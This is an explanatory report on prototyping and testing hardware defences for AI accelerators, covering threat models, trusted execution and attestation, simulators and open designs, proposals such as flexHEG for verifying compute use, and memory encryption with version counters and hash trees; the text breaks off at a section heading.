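# Prototyping and Testing Hardware Defences for AI Accelerators

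## How AI accelerators are built, attacked and prototyped

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Accelerators include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and neural processing units (NPUs), which run only neural networks and are often part of a larger chip, such as a phone's processor. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a company may spend heavily to obtain them. The accelerator has to handle the weights and the user's data in usable form, so a thief or saboteur who can reach the hardware may get around the software that protects them.

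Hardware defences are circuits and the firmware that runs them. They make such attacks fail or take more effort. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) divides what needs protecting into three categories: confidentiality (nobody copies the model or the user's input), integrity (nobody alters the weights or the answer) and availability (the accelerator keeps serving valid requests).

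Few researchers can test a new defence on the chip it is meant to protect, because manufacturers do not publish their designs and outsiders cannot change them. Researchers instead use simulators, open designs, reconfigurable chips and small test chips. A simulation may show that a defence slows a model by 5%, but it does not show that a probe on the memory bus would read only ciphertext. The rest of this report examines which security claims each kind of test can support.

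### One layer through an accelerator

Most layers of a neural network compute something close to *y = f(Wx + b)*. Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* its matrix of weights, *b* a list of constants, and *f* a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, or 16 MiB at one byte each. Fast on-chip memory takes up too much area to hold a whole model, so the weights sit in separate memory chips (DRAM) and the accelerator loads one block at a time.

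In NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, a management processor first writes the layer's configuration into the accelerator's registers over a narrow control bus, then sends an "activate" command, according to NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer*. The configuration describes the layer and specifies where its data is stored. Reading it reveals the shape of the model, and anyone who can write to it may be able to point the accelerator at another program's memory.

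The accelerator then fetches weights and inputs by direct memory access (DMA), reading memory without the processor handling each transfer. DRAM is the most valuable target on the route because it holds the complete model. Weights also stay fixed while a model answers requests, so a single flipped bit can affect every later answer until someone reloads them. The bus between memory and accelerator carries the same data in pieces, along with the address of each piece. An attacker can learn about the model from the addresses alone. One layer's output is the next layer's input, and Lee and colleagues describe attacks that use this pattern of writes and reads to work out where layers begin and how large they are.

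Arriving data goes into fast on-chip memory that software manages explicitly. This memory is usually called a scratchpad, and NVDLA's version is called the "convolution buffer". The multipliers need unencrypted numbers, so the scratchpad holds weights unencrypted even in a system that encrypts its DRAM. If two customers' tasks take turns on the accelerator, the second may be able to read data the first left in the scratchpad.

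NVIDIA's *Unit Description* explains that a sequence controller feeds data from the buffer to the matrix unit, and an accumulator adds up the partial sums. NVDLA can have from 32 to 4,096 multiply-and-add circuits. The current these circuits draw depends on the numbers passing through them, and an eavesdropper can measure it. A disturbance at the wrong moment produces a wrong sum.

Another unit applies *f*, and the result usually goes back over the bus to DRAM. Some configurations pass it straight to the next unit through a small on-chip queue, which exposes less of it. The accelerator raises an interrupt to signal that the task is complete, and the processor sends the next layer. An attacker who alters the final result in memory changes the answer without modifying the model.

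### Attackers by what they can reach

A threat model defines what the attacker can access and do, and which parts of the system the designer trusts. Sorting attackers by what they can access is practical because it determines where a defence must be placed.

The attacker with the least access is another customer of the same machine. Cloud operators often run several customers' programs on one computer, and each of these tenants can run code but has no special privileges. A malicious tenant may look for leftover data, measure delays in shared components to infer what another tenant is doing, or try Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly activating adjacent rows of memory. A tenant can sometimes even carry out attacks that seem to need physical access to the hardware. Lee and colleagues report that on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable logic) shared by several cloud users, attackers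 have measured a victim's power draw and induced faults from a circuit elsewhere on the same chip.

A hostile operating system or hypervisor (the program that divides a machine among tenants) is far more dangerous. This software loads the model, allocates memory and writes to the accelerator's registers. An attacker who controls it can take the data on the host without attacking the accelerator. In a cloud, the machine's owner has this control by default.

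An attacker with physical access can bypass the software. DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer when cold. Researchers have used this "cold-boot" effect to recover a model from the host memory of a commercial edge accelerator, which is used in devices outside the data centre. An attacker can also put a probe on the memory bus to record and alter traffic. Many data-centre GPUs have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor, with no exposed bus to tap, and Lee and colleagues note that some researchers therefore treat HBM as trusted. A defence against memory-bus probes is more useful for a device with separate memory chips than for a GPU with HBM in its package.

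Power draw and electromagnetic radiation are side channels, which are physical traces of a computation that leak information about it. The attacker records many traces and looks for the guess at the secret that fits them best. By 2024, researchers had recovered the outlines of simple images, such as handwritten digits, and the layer structure of models on commercial accelerators, but an attempt to extract weights from a commercial edge accelerator did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. Weights are hard to extract because many multiplications happen at once, which blurs the trace, and because a model has far more secret numbers than a cipher, which has a single key of 128 or 256 bits.

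Other attackers cause errors in the chip with a glitch in its clock or power supply, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. Neural networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so random faults may do little harm, but chosen faults can do much more. In one attack that Lee and colleagues review, 10 to 20 bit flips, selected with full knowledge of the model, reduced a network to random guessing. Attacks can also work without knowledge of the model. In one, glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly degraded the accuracy of an accelerator on an FPGA. Software can also cause faults. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites the CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks, which abused processors' power-management controls to break Arm's and Intel's protected areas.

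Finally, an attacker can act before the chip exists. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. It usually has a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which then leaks data, corrupts results or drains the battery. Chip companies buy blocks of design from third parties and send finished layouts to outside factories, and an attacker could insert a Trojan at any of these handovers. Ordinary factory tests may never set off the trigger. A Trojan can also undercut other defences, since it may sit inside the encryption engine.

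Oesch and colleagues group attackers of edge devices into four profiles: someone who can only send inputs, someone who controls software, someone who holds the device, and a laboratory that can open the chip and probe its wires. They treat supply-chain compromise separately, and they warn that the profiles are not strictly ranked by capability, since holding a device does not automatically give control of its protected area. They also want every security claim to include the number of queries, power traces and captured devices the attacker is assumed to have, along with the time and equipment. This seems right, because "resists power analysis" could mean that an attack failed after a thousand traces or after ten million.

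Research on accelerator memory commonly assumes a more limited attacker. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) both assume that the accelerator chip is secure and that everything outside it, including memory and buses, is hostile. Both exclude power and electromagnetic leakage. These limits keep a study manageable, but a design that stops bus probing could still leak its weights through the power supply, and no experiment would have tested for it.

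### Where a defence can sit

"Defensive layer" can mean logic inside the chip, a controller on its bus, firmware anchored in a root of trust, or a physical enclosure. These differ in which attacks they can stop and who can build them.

Logic inside the chip is closest to the data. An engine beside the memory controller can encrypt each block on its way to DRAM, and a check in the DMA unit can block access to forbidden addresses. The usual objections are that such logic slows the chip and takes up area. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some designers encrypt memory without also protecting its integrity because of the overhead, although this is a recognised risk. Only the chip's designer can add such logic to a commercial accelerator, so everyone else has to test it on a substitute.

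A bus controller is a separate device between the host computer and the accelerator. It can encrypt or filter the traffic between them, and it can work with an accelerator that the controller's builder cannot modify. It has no control inside the accelerator, so it cannot isolate two tasks from each other there.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Its protection begins with a root of trust, the small hardware component that holds the first keys and starts the chain of checks at boot. Each piece of code must pass a check before it runs, and the device can refuse old versions with known flaws. Oesch and colleagues point out that an officially approved version may itself be malicious, which these checks would not catch.

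An enclosure makes it harder for someone with physical access to tamper with the device. Sensors can detect abnormal voltage or temperature, or an opened case, and the device can respond by erasing its keys. However, an attacker who deliberately triggers this erasure might disable a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

### Trusted execution, attestation and the trusted computing base

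A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects its code and data from the operating system and the machine's owner. Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA provide TEEs on CPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that they place the root of trust in the chip vendor's hardware rather than the cloud provider's software, which can still manage the protected work. The provider can therefore refuse to run the work, so a TEE does little to ensure availability. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 data-centre GPUs support a TEE that spans the CPU and GPU, which agree on a shared key using the standard SPDM protocol.

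A customer also needs a way to check that the protection is switched on. Attestation provides this through a signed statement from the device of what hardware and software it is running. In a typical scheme, the chip holds a private signing key that never leaves it. At boot, the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, which acts as a short fingerprint. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the device signs the hash and the number and returns them. The customer checks the signature against the vendor's certificate and the hash against a list of approved versions. If both match, the customer releases the model or the key that decrypts it. The random number prevents an attacker from passing off an old statement as a new one.

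A valid attestation identifies the code but does not show whether that code has flaws. It also covers only the parts that the device measured. Oesch and colleagues note that an attestation of the processor gives the customer no information about the accelerator attached to it.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a TEE that spans a processor and a GPU, it includes both chips, their firmware and the software inside the protected area. Designers try to keep it small because a mistake in any part of it can defeat the claim. What they move outside it also affects which claims they can make. Slalom, a scheme that Oesch and colleagues discuss, keeps a small TEE, runs the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary accelerator and then verifies the results. The scheme can also hide the user's inputs, but it leaves the weights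 exposed on the accelerator, so it supports a claim that the computation is correct but not that the model is protected from theft.

### From architectural model to product

A chip design passes through several forms before anyone can buy the chip, and different measurements become possible at each.

| Stage | What exists | What engineers can measure | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural model | A program that imitates the chip's main parts | Running time and memory traffic | Circuit bugs, physical leakage |
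| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Code that describes the logic from one clock cycle to the next | Whether the logic obeys stated rules; estimates of area and power | Long workloads; leakage from finished silicon |
| FPGA | The same logic on a reconfigurable chip | Behaviour with a real operating system and whole models | The final chip's speed, power draw and radiation |
| Test chip | A small fabricated chip | Actual power traces, response to faults, energy | Behaviour at commercial scale |
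| Product | A commercial chip with its firmware and drivers | Cost in use; success or failure of attacks on the whole system | Much of the internal design |

RTL is precise, but simulating it in software is very slow. *Chipyard* (Amid, Biancolin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small accelerator takes 4 billion clock cycles to run four images through ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Simulating the RTL in software would take several days, while an FPGA system at 100 MHz runs the same number of cycles in 40 seconds. The problem is much worse for a GPU. *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware* (Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues) cites an estimate of up to 10,000 days to analyse how faults affect a single network layer at RTL. That analysis covers accidental faults. A deliberate attacker chooses the most damaging fault, so testing with random faults is a weaker measure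 of security than of reliability.

"Tested on an FPGA" can describe two different experiments. In FPGA prototyping, the design runs on a board, and its timing depends partly on the memory and other devices attached to that board. In FPGA-accelerated simulation, the system also models the timing of those devices, so engineers can repeat a run exactly. Testing a defence against timing leaks requires this control over timing, or at least an account of how the board affected the measurements.

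The software run on a prototype affects which flaws testing can find. In *Gemmini*, Genc, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran their open accelerator design under Linux and found that it sometimes read regions of physical memory without the proper permissions. Earlier "bare-metal" runs, with no operating system, had not flagged these violations. They also found a deadlock that occurred only when Linux switched tasks at particular moments. Tests of a security claim about isolation should catch such unauthorised reads, which the bare-metal runs could not do.

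Tests of power and radiation require the finished chip, because the results depend on its transistors and wires, which differ from those of an FPGA carrying the same logic. However, Gnad and colleagues observe that physical experiments are very effective at measuring the system overall but hardly reveal which internal structure was responsible for the result.

### The stand-ins and their distance from a data-centre GPU

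According to the original paper on *Accel-Sim*, a GPU simulator, substitutes are used because companies seldom release their own simulators and do not disclose the exact details of their designs. In *A Holistic and Open-Source Approach to Efficient, Secure and Reliable AI Hardware*, Sotiropoulos, Frombach and colleagues (2026) describe proprietary and expensive tools as a barrier, which their German research project aims to lower with open tools.

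NVDLA represents the small accelerators in cameras and similar connected devices, which NVIDIA says it is designed for. It is available as RTL and as a faster simulation model. NVIDIA lists configurations with on-chip buffers of 512 KiB and 128 KiB. Testing a complete system also requires a processor connected to NVDLA. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) connects it to a processor core based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and controls it without an operating system. This setup suits efficiency research, but researchers could not use it to test a defence against a hostile operating system.

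Gemmini, from the University of California, Berkeley, generates the RTL for an accelerator after the user sets the size of the matrix unit, scratchpad and other parts. One version that Genc and colleagues evaluated has a 16-by-16 matrix unit, a 256 KB scratchpad and a 64 KB accumulator, and processes 22.8 images per second with ResNet-50 at 1 GHz. Factories have made Gemmini chips in 16 nm and 22 nm processes. Security researchers have also built on Gemmini. For example, *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (2024) describes a version that tracks tagged secret data as it computes.

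NVDLA and Gemmini connect to their processors differently, so a result about access control on one does not necessarily hold for the other. The processor controls NVDLA through registers, normally using a driver in the operating system. A user's program can command Gemmini directly with special instructions, so security depends more on the hardware that translates and checks memory addresses.

Chipyard, also from Berkeley, is a framework that assembles processors, accelerators and memory into a complete chip design. It is useful for security work because researchers can use the same source to simulate the RTL in software, run FPGA-accelerated simulations with a tool called FireSim, program an FPGA board, and produce the layout for manufacture. The current documentation lists Gemmini as the only accelerator, whereas earlier versions also included NVDLA.

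A data-centre GPU is very different from all of this, in both size and organisation. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a configuration for the H100 with 132 cores, 256 KB of fast memory in each core, and a further 50 MB of shared cache. A single core has as much fast memory as the whole scratchpad in the Gemmini example. Software decides what goes where in a scratchpad, while hardware decides in a cache, by rules that NVIDIA has mostly not published. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to work out many of these rules by experiment in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*. A method for keeping tasks apart in a scratchpad would need to be redesigned and retested before anyone could claim that it works in such a cache.

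Accel-Sim is closer to a real GPU, but it has no circuit. It records the instructions a program executes on an NVIDIA GPU, then replays this trace through a model of the chip to estimate how long the program would take on a modified design. The trace leaves out most of the data. An encryption engine in such a simulator is only a delay and some extra memory traffic, with no ciphertext to attack. Accel-Sim can therefore support a claim about a defence's performance overhead, but not a claim that the defence works.

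Even a simulator's estimates of running time need care. Wang and colleagues configured an extended version of Accel-Sim 1.3 with the memory sizes and speeds that NVIDIA documents, and found an average error of 37.7% in running time on an H100. Adding the cache behaviour they had uncovered cut this to 21.3%. Pan and colleagues' Accel-Sim 2.0, released in August 2026, has a lower average error of 13.5% on the H100 and 8.9% on the newer B200, though on a different set of programs. Errors on individual programs can be much larger than the average. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) found the earlier Accel-Sim wrong by 100% or more on 10 of 143 test programs, and by 543% on the worst.

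Comparing the same simulated chip with and without a defence may be more reliable than using either running time alone, because some of the simulator's error affects both. This helps least when the simulator is inaccurate in the part of the chip that the defence changes. For example, reads that miss in the shared cache create the DRAM traffic that an encryption engine has to process. When Pan and colleagues scaled Accel-Sim 1.x to resemble an H100, its count of reads from that cache was off by 85% on scientific programs.

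## Proposals argued on paper: hardware that verifies how an accelerator is used

Some hardware defences exist only as designs and estimates, without a simulator or a circuit. Several of them treat the accelerator's owner as the attacker, a case most threat models leave out. For example, a government might promise to keep its AI training runs below an agreed size, and a rival government would want proof. The owner's records could be false, and an inspector who read the code and weights would learn the owner's secrets.

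In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), which would let the hardware itself prove how it is used. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three-part study. David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, called in the talk *flexHEG* (2025) for hardware that protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, but that owners can still trust and nobody can use for covert surveillance.

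### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG adds a small computer with a published design, called a "guarantee processor", to the accelerator. The processor reads the data and instructions going in and out of the accelerator, checks them against a rule, and signs a certificate if the rule holds. A certificate could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the exact size of the run or anything about the model. The processor could also enforce the rule by blocking the accelerator. It would accept new rules only if enough named parties, such as several governments, had signed them.

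The technical part of the study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and Aarne, favours placing a component called an interlock on the accelerator's data path, where all traffic has to pass through it. An owner would find it hard to feed the interlock false traffic, and the interlock's designers would not need to know how the accelerator works inside.

The drawback is that encryption uses computing power, and faster connections need more of it. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB/s with its high-bandwidth memory, 900 GB/s with neighbouring GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and 128 GB/s with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. They therefore prefer to put the interlock in the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects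 a server to the data-centre network. However, GPUs linked by NVLink can exchange data without using the NIC, so an interlock in the NIC would have to treat the whole linked group as one accelerator, inside one enclosure.

The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, and seals and cameras may be enough. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the break-in itself, for instance through a change in the electrical resistance of a mesh in its wall, and can erase the accelerator's keys and permanently disable it. Guarantees about future use require a tamper-responding enclosure, because an owner who breaks an agreement openly does not mind leaving evidence.

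*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another sensor, which uses a transmitter and receiver inside the case to measure how radio waves travel through the case. A large change from the reference pattern sets off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of a radio prototype had used only metallic probes.

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades, but accelerators are harder to seal. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure must either let air or liquid through its wall or transfer the heat through the wall itself. An enclosure that nobody may open for repairs would also need spare accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions.

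### Counting operations across several accelerators

The most detailed example in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators use as a rough measure of capability. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act sets extra obligations above 10^25 operations, and that regulators currently rely on figures reported by developers.

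One training run may involve thousands of accelerators, each of which performs only a small share of the work. The interlocks would combine their counts as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then restarts it. No results from earlier work remain.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number for its accelerator and sets that accelerator's count to zero.
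3. The interlock raises the count as its accelerator works. It also keeps a log, with one entry for each accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it now holds.
4. Before sending data to another accelerator, the interlock sends its whole log.
5. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. It adds any accelerator it has not seen before. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
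6. When the model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the model.

If *L(s)* is an interlock's current count for accelerator *s* and *M(s)* is the count it receives, the merge in step 5 sets *L(s)* to max(*L(s)*, *M(s)*). Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate entries, the log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

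The log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small beside the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. That seems fair for large transfers, but a workload that sends many short messages would need a more compact log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of accelerators.

An owner could still try to launder operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as ordinary outside data. To prevent this, the proposal suggests that an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, or that the system could refuse large amounts of data until their hashes reach a certain age. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

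Step 3 is the weak point because the merging procedure assumes that each local count is correct. The interlock could read the accelerator's own performance counters, but Ansari points out that manufacturers designed these for debugging and that firmware can access them. The guarantee processor could instead recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU, which is demanding for a chip that must also be simple enough to audit.

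### Firmware, retrofits and new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to accelerators. The more secure options generally take longer and need more help from manufacturers.

| Option | Security | Work required | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE on the host processor | Produces signed records of what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else | Outside developers can write it | Near term |
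| Firmware update | Can halt an accelerator whose licence has expired; relies on the chip's existing protection against physical attack | The manufacturer has to help and sign the update | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted hardware | Can use a purpose-built processor, but an attacker may try to disconnect it | New components and enclosures for existing servers | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
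| Hardware built into new accelerators | Best access to data and hardest to bypass | The manufacturer has to change the chip or its board | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last figure combines the one to four years needed to change the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer used in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. New chips could not have met that date even if manufacturers had started in 2025. This explains the interest in replacing the NIC.

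They guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. Ansari observes that nobody has published how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor, so it is unclear which of these limits a real system would meet.

### The parts that have to come first

Petrie and Aarne's plan has four component projects and a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Adapting seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure would take an estimated 2 to 10 person-years. Studying existing NICs would take 2 to 4 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor another 10 to 40. A system for recording and verifying which operations an accelerator performs on which data would take about 24 person-years. Software that checks those records against rules would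 take 4 person-years for simple rules, such as an operation count, and at least 10 more for harder ones, such as detecting reinforcement learning. These estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts.

Some pieces of this hardware exist or are in development. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use. These could help check a developer's claims, but the prototype is not a guarantee processor on the data path. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for roots of trust, could serve as starting points for that processor. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, but the advertisement does not report a test. The working prototype most similar to the interlock is ccAI, a security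 controller on the PCIe bus that Wang et al. (2025) built for a different purpose.

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and placed flexHEG in the category "requires R&D", which covers plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. The rating relies on published work, so it would miss anything a company had built privately, and it does not cover the rest of 2026. Still, it is strong evidence that nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete system a year after the flexHEG study appeared.

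### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Rival governments would both have to trust the guarantee processor, although either might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes a design to avoid this problem. The design leaves the accelerators unmodified and monitors all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. Each side supplies some of the monitoring devices and can check what the other side's devices do.

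The traffic passes through a "Secure Gateway Device", which works in four steps:

1. It overwrites parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, such as some port numbers, because they could carry hidden messages. The replacement values are random. The operator and the inspector each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
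2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of this signal. The operator can therefore confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the original data. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation.

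The inspector can check a random sample instead of every record. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce 40 GB/s of output, with each GPU generating 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second and each token taking up about 200 bytes once packaged for the user. Twelve hashing circuits could handle this load, using about 13% of an FPGA that costs roughly $4,000. Storing a year of output would require about €22.5 million worth of disks, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This part of the argument is convincing because they assume very inefficient packaging and the components are already on sale.

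Hidden messages in the model's answers are a much harder problem. Rerunning a model does not always reproduce the same output, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this comes to 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. They hope to stop this leak by making the computation exactly repeatable. The design also assumes that the operator has no other connection to the cluster, such as a concealed radio. It aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work itself.

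Hashes could also reveal tokens to the inspector. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Hashing at least ten tokens together would make this impractical.

The proposed demonstration would use one AI server, one FPGA-based gateway and one verification server. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. So far they have run a Python simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 8,000 times below the estimated load, and they state that the design still needs empirical validation. The demonstration could test whether the gateway preserves normal connections and produces hashes that both sides accept. It would provide little evidence about whether inspectors could find every other route by which data could leave a large data centre.

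### A guard layer for edge chips

*3D Guard-Layer* (2025), by Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, applies on-chip monitoring to a different problem, protecting cars, drones and medical devices from outside attackers. It proposes stacking a second layer of silicon on the AI chip or connecting one beside it. The extra layer would monitor activity, temperature and power, and run backup models that could take over during an attack.

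Kurshan and colleagues did not build or simulate the system, but they outline its software and estimate its added cost, which ranges from 3.75% for expensive devices to nearly 60% for the cheapest. They also estimate that 100,000 vertical connections would take up at most 0.47% of the chip's area, a figure that appears to count only the connections themselves. At the stated spacing of 10 micrometres, the array would cover about 10 mm², or nearly 7% of the smallest chip they consider, although designers might use some of the space between the connections. They report no measurements of how many attacks the layer would detect or how often it would raise a false alarm.

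### Tampering, abuse and older chips

The most serious technical objection to flexHEG is that the owner has the hardware and plenty of time to attack it. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but reply that the defences only have to make cheating not worthwhile. An owner who wants to hide a large training run would have to tamper with many devices without inspectors, whistleblowers or foreign intelligence agencies noticing. This is a reasonable answer for treaty verification but not for theft, because a thief may need to open only one device to copy a model's weights. A stolen signing key would also let an attacker forge certificates, as researchers have already done with commercial attestation.

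Owners might worry that someone else could use the mechanism against them. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This prevents remote destruction, but their design may also require a firmware update every three months to keep the accelerator running. Whoever approves the updates could shut down a country's accelerators by not approving one. Ansari regards this kind of leverage as the main political obstacle to remote disablement.

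Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any rule, or limiting flexHEG to verification so that it cannot block anything. Another option is a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, though Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a security flaw in this fallback could not be fixed without the users' cooperation.

Petrie and colleagues respond to the concern about surveillance by arguing that the checks happen inside the device and the owner decides whether to share the certificate. They add that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. That would do little to reassure an owner who fears a hidden channel, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can verify the hardware. In the third part of the study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could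 each supply a processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. This would make it harder for either bloc to exploit a backdoor, but a bloc could disable the device by making its own processor give a different output. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, and Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences harder to verify than chip logic or software. They suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

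*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older accelerators would continue to run for years with limited or no guarantees. Retrofitting would cover some of them, and Aarne and Petrie propose an international register for the rest. The register would depend on inspections and intelligence work to find undeclared chips.

### What a feasibility study can establish

Calculation can rule out a design before anyone spends money on it. Petrie and Aarne considered having every device store a complete record of the cluster's operations. At 10 KB per second from each accelerator, a million accelerators would produce 10 GB/s, faster than a device's solid-state drive could write. They concluded that large clusters would generally need to divide up the analysis, whereas the operation count fits in a 30 MB log. A feasibility study can also identify the assumptions a design depends on, such as a trustworthy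 local count in flexHEG or the absence of hidden connections in the fingerprinting scheme.

Calculation is much less useful for estimating how hard a system is to defeat. The time needed to open an enclosure unnoticed depends on its materials and the attacker's skill, and the rate of false alarms depends on real workloads and repairs. Even a correct protocol may run on a processor with a flaw its designers did not foresee. Assessing these factors requires a physical device and people trying to break it. Performance is easier to study in advance with a simulator.

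## Simulator studies: encrypting and authenticating accelerator memory

Memory encryption suits simulation because its main overhead is extra traffic between the accelerator and its DRAM, which a simulator can count. Most designs assume an attacker who can reach only what lies outside the chip, a common assumption in this research. The designs use similar cryptography and differ mainly in how much metadata the chip has to fetch along with its data.

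### One write, one read and one failed replay

The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which turns 16 bytes of input into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. In "counter mode", the chip does not put the data itself through AES. It encrypts a number that it will never use again, then combines the result, called a pad, with the data:

*C* = *P* XOR AES_K(address || version)

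Here *P* is the data, *C* is the ciphertext and *K* is the key. The version number goes up each time the chip writes to that address, and || joins the two numbers end to end. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying the same pad twice restores the data. For example, 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101, and 1101 XOR 0110 is 1011. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) explains that this mode hides the delay of AES because the chip can compute the pad while it waits for the data.

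The chip must never encrypt twice with the same address and version under the same key. If it used one pad for two plaintexts, *P1* and *P2*, the pad would cancel out, and the XOR of their ciphertexts, *C1* XOR *C2*, would equal *P1* XOR *P2*. Anyone who had both ciphertexts and knew one plaintext could then work out the other. Pads differ between locations because the address differs, and between successive writes to one location because the version changes.

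Encryption alone does not stop tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The chip therefore computes a MAC for each block from the data, the address, the version and a secret key, and stores it with the block. An attacker without the key has a 1 in 2^64 chance of guessing a valid 8-byte MAC.

A general-purpose processor has too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so it stores them in DRAM, where an attacker can change them. A hash tree protects them. The chip hashes the version numbers in groups, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until only one value is left, called the root, which stays on the chip.

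Suppose a 64-byte block at address 4096 holds part of a layer's output at version 6. To write a new result, the chip raises the version to 7 and generates four pads, one for each 16-byte piece of the block. It encrypts the data, computes a new MAC, and stores the ciphertext, MAC and version in DRAM. It then updates the hashes above that version number in the tree, up to the root.

To read the block, the chip fetches the ciphertext, MAC and version. It checks version 7 against the tree, recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one. If both checks succeed, it regenerates the four pads and decrypts the data.

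Suppose an attacker copies the ciphertext, MAC and version while the block is at version 6, and later puts all three back. The MAC is valid, because the chip made it for this data, address and version. However, the old version number no longer matches the hash above it. The attacker can restore the old hashes at every level in DRAM but cannot change the root, so the check fails there and the chip rejects the data.

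### The cost in traffic and circuits

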